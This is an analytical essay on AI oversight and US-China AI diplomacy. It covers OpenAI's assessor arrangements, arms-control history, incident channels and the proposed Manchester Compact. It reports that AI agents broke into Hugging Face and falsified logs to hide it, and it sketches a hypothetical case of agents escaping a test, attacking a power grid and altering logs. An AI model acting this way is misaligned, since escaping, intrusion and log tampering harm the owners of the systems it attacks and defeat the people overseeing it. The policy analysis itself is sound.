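ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors get, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

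The terms for talking to staff are much tighter. Apollo can freely interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

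These rules would discourage employees who have bad news and lack management's approval from talking to an inspector, though they are the people an inspector most needs to meet. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks this may make other employees more reluctant to talk, whether or not the firings were justified. All three former employees see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

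Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and sets different terms for each assessor. That's a fair criticism of the programme as a check on the company, but it undervalues the technical work, since Apollo may well find out whether the safeguards would detect a deceptive model. But as Mowshowitz observes, none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was supposed to be an embedded evaluator's main job. California's lawsuit against the company alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, a number that an assessor who sees only one training run can't verify.

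Even with more access, evaluators would need enough time to use it. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Inspectors of advanced AI will probably have to rely on AI too, and a rival state would then want to know who built the inspectors' model.

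### Could it work between rival states?

Anthropic and OpenAI worried that the staff of a nonprofit in Berkeley might take secrets to a competitor. They would be very unlikely to give a Chinese official the same laptop and pass, and Chinese developers would be just as reluctant to give them to an American official. The Chinese government would also suspect that the scheme was meant to preserve the American lead.

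China doesn't have embedded evaluators at home either. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the country's regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but that the rules don't give an independent evaluator a continuing role while a company develops a model.

Each country could appoint its own evaluators and exchange their conclusions. Americans may accept METR's judgement about Anthropic without seeing the redacted evidence, because METR has a reputation to protect and can object in public. Beijing has much less reason to accept it, and Washington would have even less reason to trust an evaluator whom the Chinese government could silence. Inspectors from neutral countries would be more credible to both sides, but few of them would know enough about frontier AI, and they could still leak or sell what they saw.

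Dividing the job would probably work better. Foreign inspectors would count chips, measure power and use a sealed computer to check the declared training runs, while domestic evaluators examined capabilities and methods. The foreign inspectors would learn how much computing power the other side had, which is sensitive, but wouldn't see the models. The United States and the Soviet Union limited exposure differently in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which ended intrusive inspections after a set period. Temporary inspections suit a one-off count of existing chips better than a limit on training, because a country could start a forbidden run the day after the inspectors left.

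Foreign inspectors working this way could enforce a cap on very large training runs, but not a speed limit like the one Amodei wants. To enforce a waiting period, they would need to know when staff began to use a model and for what, which only someone who could read the company's internal records would know.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in the dead zone should regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A government can complain about a cyberattack on its hospitals without knowing anything about the model behind it, and neither side has to open a laboratory to inspectors. But a ban on acts can be enforced only after the damage is done, and only if somebody notices the attack.

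## What limits have rival states agreed on?

Some limits between enemies have held without inspectors. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States and Germany all had large stocks of poison gas, yet none of them used it against the others on the battlefield. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this limit held partly because it was simple. If some gas were allowed, each side would have to guess how much, where and against whom, and enemies who can barely talk to each other are unlikely to guess the same answers.

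Schelling called an answer that stands out in this way a focal point. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange it in advance. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is better than 11.40 only because each person expects the other to pick it. A limit of zero stands out among possible limits on a weapon in much the same way.

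A total ban is also easier to police than a higher limit, because a photograph of a single weapon is enough to show a breach. If a state is allowed 100 weapons and its rivals' spies can count them only to within 10%, it could keep 110 without giving anyone clear evidence that it had cheated.

A clear line isn't enough, though. Japan used gas against China during the same war, and China had no gas to use in return. Fear of retaliation was probably a major reason armies in Europe didn't use gas against each other.

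### Three treaties

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships, and the three largest navies agreed to start almost no new ones for ten years. The five couldn't agree on a total for cruisers, the smaller ships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade, so they limited only the size of each ship. Apart from aircraft carriers, which had their own rules, any warship above 10,000 tons or with a gun wider than 8 inches counted as a battleship. The negotiators also had to define a ship's weight, which they measured with its crew and ammunition aboard but without fuel.

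Before the treaty, most cruisers were much smaller than its 10,000-ton limit. Afterward, all five navies built cruisers at or near the limit, with 8-inch guns, and Italy's Zara class far exceeded it. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan capped their numbers of 8-inch cruisers, and all three then built large cruisers with guns of about 6 inches. Japan fitted its Mogami class with turrets that could be swapped for 8-inch ones, and swapped them after the treaties had lapsed.

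The ban on new battleships held much better. Apart from two British ships that the treaty allowed, the three largest navies started none until 1937. But their governments had also accepted a 5:5:3 ratio for battleship tonnage. That ratio is a point on a scale, so it counts against the simplest version of Schelling's argument. Japan had wanted 10:10:7, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would accept less.

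In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers for long-range land-based missiles for five years, at 1,054 for the Americans and about 1,600 for the Soviets. They set separate limits for submarines. They counted launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not detect.

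The United States had already begun to fit missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. By the mid-1970s, 550 of its land-based missiles carried three warheads each and the other 504 carried one. The same 1,054 launchers therefore held 2,154 warheads. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that could carry up to ten warheads.

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970. The United States had already tested them and proposed a ban on further tests. The Soviet Union, which hadn't tested any, proposed to ban production but allow testing. Each proposal favored the country that made it, and neither was accepted.

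SALT I also never defined a "heavy" missile, though the two sides agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviets declined to accept. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the light one it replaced. American critics called this cheating, although the Soviets had never accepted a definition that the SS-19 violated.

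The Biological Weapons Convention, also opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons entirely. Its members promise never to make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody knew how to engineer at the time, and it has needed no new numerical limits in more than 50 years.

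However, purpose is hard to see from outside. A factory can use the same equipment to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write the ban and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection scheme, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

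States find it easier to agree on "none" than on a number, as Schelling argued, but a ban restrains a rival only if others can see when it breaks the ban. States can also keep to a numerical limit if others can see what is being counted, as they did with launchers, but they will then compete in whatever the limit doesn't cover.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The agreements between the United States and China concern who makes certain military decisions and how each government hears about an accident. The two countries have not set any numerical limit on AI.

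Officials from the United States and China first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024, a meeting that Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes as "setting up the table". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China.

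When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart the talks. During Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had reached an understanding about military AI.

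Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's wording for September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the White House's. For Shenzhen, China's account comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and the American account comes from a television interview with Bessent.

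| Agreement | Washington's wording | Beijing's wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024: nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of the decision to use them | The same |
| September 2026: dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits", which meets next "by November" | An "AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits", which meets next "in November" |
| September 2026: incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
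| November 2026: military AI | Humans "involved in any military decisions"; no autonomy for "major military actions" | Xi said AI should always remain "under human control" |

Apart from the name for the technology, the September versions are almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated a text. The White House used Trump's preferred name and said that China had agreed to use it too, but China's list doesn't mention this and uses "AI" throughout. The Shenzhen versions share only the idea of human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

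#### Did November add any detail?

Nine days before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. Trump also told NBC that guardrails were good, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

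The dialogue itself may have taken place a week later, on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. It says Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led the September round, and officials prepared the next one through the two countries' trade talks. No agreed definitions, list of reportable incidents or named contacts had become public by early December. The governments may have exchanged contacts privately, but they hadn't announced which agencies would answer a call. If trade officials still run the channel when something goes wrong, they will have to find colleagues who understand computer networks and weapons.

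The two militaries have their own channels. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and their crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2–3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Neither government has explained how these channels would fit with the one for AI.

### "Incident", "major" and "involved"

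Three words carry most of the weight in these agreements, and the governments have defined none of them.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew what kind of "incident" would justify using the channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash.

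Specialists gave VOA different answers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

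These definitions would produce very different channels. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If they had done the same to a Chinese company, the break-in would have met Triolo's test immediately but might never have met Chan's, because nobody would have been hurt. Triolo's definition would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and officials who receive one every day may stop reading them carefully.

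"Major" is vague, as "heavy" was in SALT I. Sinking an aircraft carrier is clearly a major military action. Switching off part of a power grid for an hour might be, and so might 500 small drone strikes that no commander would call major individually.

Bessent said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported. "Involved" is vague enough that a general could order an operation to begin, let AI choose every target, and still comply.

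The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is clearer because it concerns one decision, which very few people have the authority to make. But a president with ten minutes to decide may rely on an AI system's judgement that missiles are on their way. The president would still make the decision, but would have very little chance of correcting a mistake.

#### What counts as meaningful control?

The most specific proposals come from an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes recommendations that two participants published shortly before the September summit. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of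 Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack the systems that control them. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

Jiang wants a definition because the two countries could otherwise use identical words to justify very different amounts of autonomy. Their policies already allow for this. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and lets the appropriate level vary with the weapon and the situation. At the United Nations, China has described unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that, among other things, operate without human intervention throughout and cannot be switched off. A weapon with an off switch would fall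 outside that description, even if its operator understood little of what it was doing.

A useful definition would need conditions that someone can check. One version might require that a named person knows what the system is about to do and why, has time to examine the evidence, can stop the action, and is accountable for the result. Time is the easiest to measure. An officer who approves 600 targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking all 600 in one shift would take ten officers.

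But once human control depends on how much time and evidence a person has, it is no longer the all-or-nothing kind of line Schelling described. "No AI decisions" is like "no gas", whereas "enough human control" is closer to "some gas". Negotiators would have to agree on how much control is enough, and each country would want a threshold that suited its own weapons. Outsiders also can't see how long an officer in another country's command post spent on a decision. That is a good reason to begin by completely banning autonomous attacks on a few targets, such as nuclear command systems. A victim could at least establish that somebody had attacked the system, though perhaps not whether a person gave the order.

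According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would also start with nuclear weapons, but he thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines within those systems instead.

### One accident and a notification rule

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must tell the World Health Organization about an outbreak within 24 hours if it judges that at least two of four conditions are met: the outbreak has a serious impact, it is unusual or unexpected, it might spread across borders, and it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends these rules as a model for AI, along with the standard scale nuclear regulators use to describe accidents so that they don't have to argue about terms in an emergency.

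An AI version, invented here for illustration, might ask:

- Did an AI system go beyond its operator's instructions?
- Did it enter or damage computers in the other country?
- Did it affect anything on an agreed list, such as power, finance, hospitals or nuclear command?
- Could the other government mistake it for an attack?

Two yeses would oblige a government to send a first notice within six hours of learning about the incident.

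Imagine that 500 agents escape from an American company's test and break into a power company in Guangdong. All four answers are yes, so the incident clearly qualifies. Timing is the difficulty:

| Hours after the break-in | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agents enter the power company's network, and nobody in the United States knows |
| 2 | Chinese engineers trace the traffic to an American data centre |
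| 20 | The developer notices the break-in, late because the agents altered its logs |
| 92 | The developer reaches its 72-hour deadline for telling New York State |
| 98 | Washington's six hours run out, if New York passed on the report at once |

Beijing would have spent four days wondering whether the United States had attacked it. Under California's 15-day deadline, the delay could exceed two weeks. Triolo is therefore right that each country first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. In this case the developer would have to tell the federal government within an hour or two.

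Even that would be too slow for the first day, since the Chinese engineers knew about the break-in 18 hours before the developer did. The rule should also let the victim ask about a break-in. If Beijing called at hour two, Washington would have to reply within an hour, even if it could only say that it hadn't ordered the operation and was looking for the source.

#### Would Beijing believe the reply?

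A government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 20% chance that the break-in was deliberate. It thinks Washington would send a notice after 90% of real accidents, but would also send a false one after 60% of deliberate attacks. After a notice arrives, the chance of an attack is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%.

The notice has barely helped. Suppose it counts only if Washington also has the agents shut down and hands over the addresses of the machines they used. Attackers would hate to do either, so perhaps only 10% would comply. The chance of an attack then falls to about 3%. A good rule would therefore specify what a notice must contain as well as when to send it.

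Silence, by contrast, raises Beijing's estimate when it expects notice, so a hotline that nobody answers can be more dangerous than no hotline. The estimate rises from 20% to 50% if Beijing expects the simpler kind of notice, and to 69% if it expects the more demanding kind.

Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. The two governments could avoid some of this delay by approving a few replies in advance, so that a duty officer could send "not ordered by us, investigating" without waiting for senior officials.

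In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposes a more modest start, with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies that could later grow into a full crisis system. She adds that any duty officer would face a problem, because the people who understand frontier models mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

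Mengesha suggests that companies, cloud providers and governments file plans in advance for how they would respond to particular events. He proposes a registry run by a public authority, but two rival states could exchange short versions of their plans. If China's network defences automatically strike back at the source of an attack, it would help the US government to know that before an American agent gets loose. Each side would have to decide how much to reveal, since a detailed plan would also help an attacker.

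### The Manchester Compact

The British government wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that a tipping point might be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

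The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement on limits, because it includes the United States, China, India and most other large economies. Its members have already agreed on AI in general terms. In 2019 they endorsed principles for "human-centred" AI. In 2023 the United States and China both signed a British-sponsored declaration at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier models, but neither document required anyone to stop doing anything.

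The compact would be more useful if it defined its terms, and disclosure of incidents is the best one to define. If 20 governments used the same four questions and form, a company whose agents broke into computers in five countries wouldn't face five incompatible reporting systems. Independent checks would be much harder to agree on, since the G20 includes rivals that won't let each other's inspectors examine their models.

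Neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, is an obvious supporter. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. China prefers the United Nations as the main channel for global AI governance, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). G20 members normally decide by consensus, so either country could insist on vaguer wording. Britain has no comprehensive AI law to offer as a model, and Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come first.

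### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Supporters of narrow agreements argue that broader ones are unlikely to be achievable. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow, according to VOA. The Carnegie Endowment goes further and considers a grand bargain undesirable as well as unrealistic. It would reject any deal that gave China advanced chips in return for promises about safety. If they are right, rejecting a small agreement would usually mean having no agreement at all.

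Small agreements might also lead to larger ones. Sun proposes extending the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France, Russia and the United Nations, and adding detailed rules for assessing risks. Officials who have exchanged routine reports for two years may find it easier to discuss something dangerous. Experts have begun some of this groundwork in the unofficial talks. At the thirteenth round, held in Dubai in November 2025, participants worked through scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

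Others worry that leaders will accept a small agreement in place of a limit on development. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing the most advanced work. At the summit, they agreed to a dialogue and a communication channel. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and wouldn't affect the contest for supremacy in AI. Nothing the two countries have agreed to limits how fast they can develop AI.

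The history of nuclear testing supports both views. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Fallout declined, and so did public pressure to end testing. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground. Governments didn't finish negotiating a total ban until 1996, and it has never come into force. Yet the same three governments sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements limiting nuclear arms in 1972.

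Besides freezing the number of missile launchers, SALT I confirmed that each side could watch the other by satellite without interference. The two governments also set up a standing commission where officials could argue about suspected breaches. Later negotiators used both. In 1991, 19 years after SALT I, the two countries agreed to limit warheads and let inspectors check how many a missile carried. Both arsenals had grown enormously in the meantime.

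A small agreement is therefore most useful when it creates something a larger one will need, such as a shared definition, a record of past incidents or an office whose staff know their counterparts. That makes the incident channel more promising than the understanding on military AI, though the understanding sounds more ambitious. By using the channel regularly, each government would learn what the other considers serious and whether it reports honestly, including when the truth is embarrassing. They would learn little beyond what they knew in 2024 from another statement that humans should stay in control.

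Even a good channel wouldn't lead to limits on development by itself. Governments usually report accidents after they happen, and their reporting can improve even as the accidents get worse. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least decide who will answer calls on each side.
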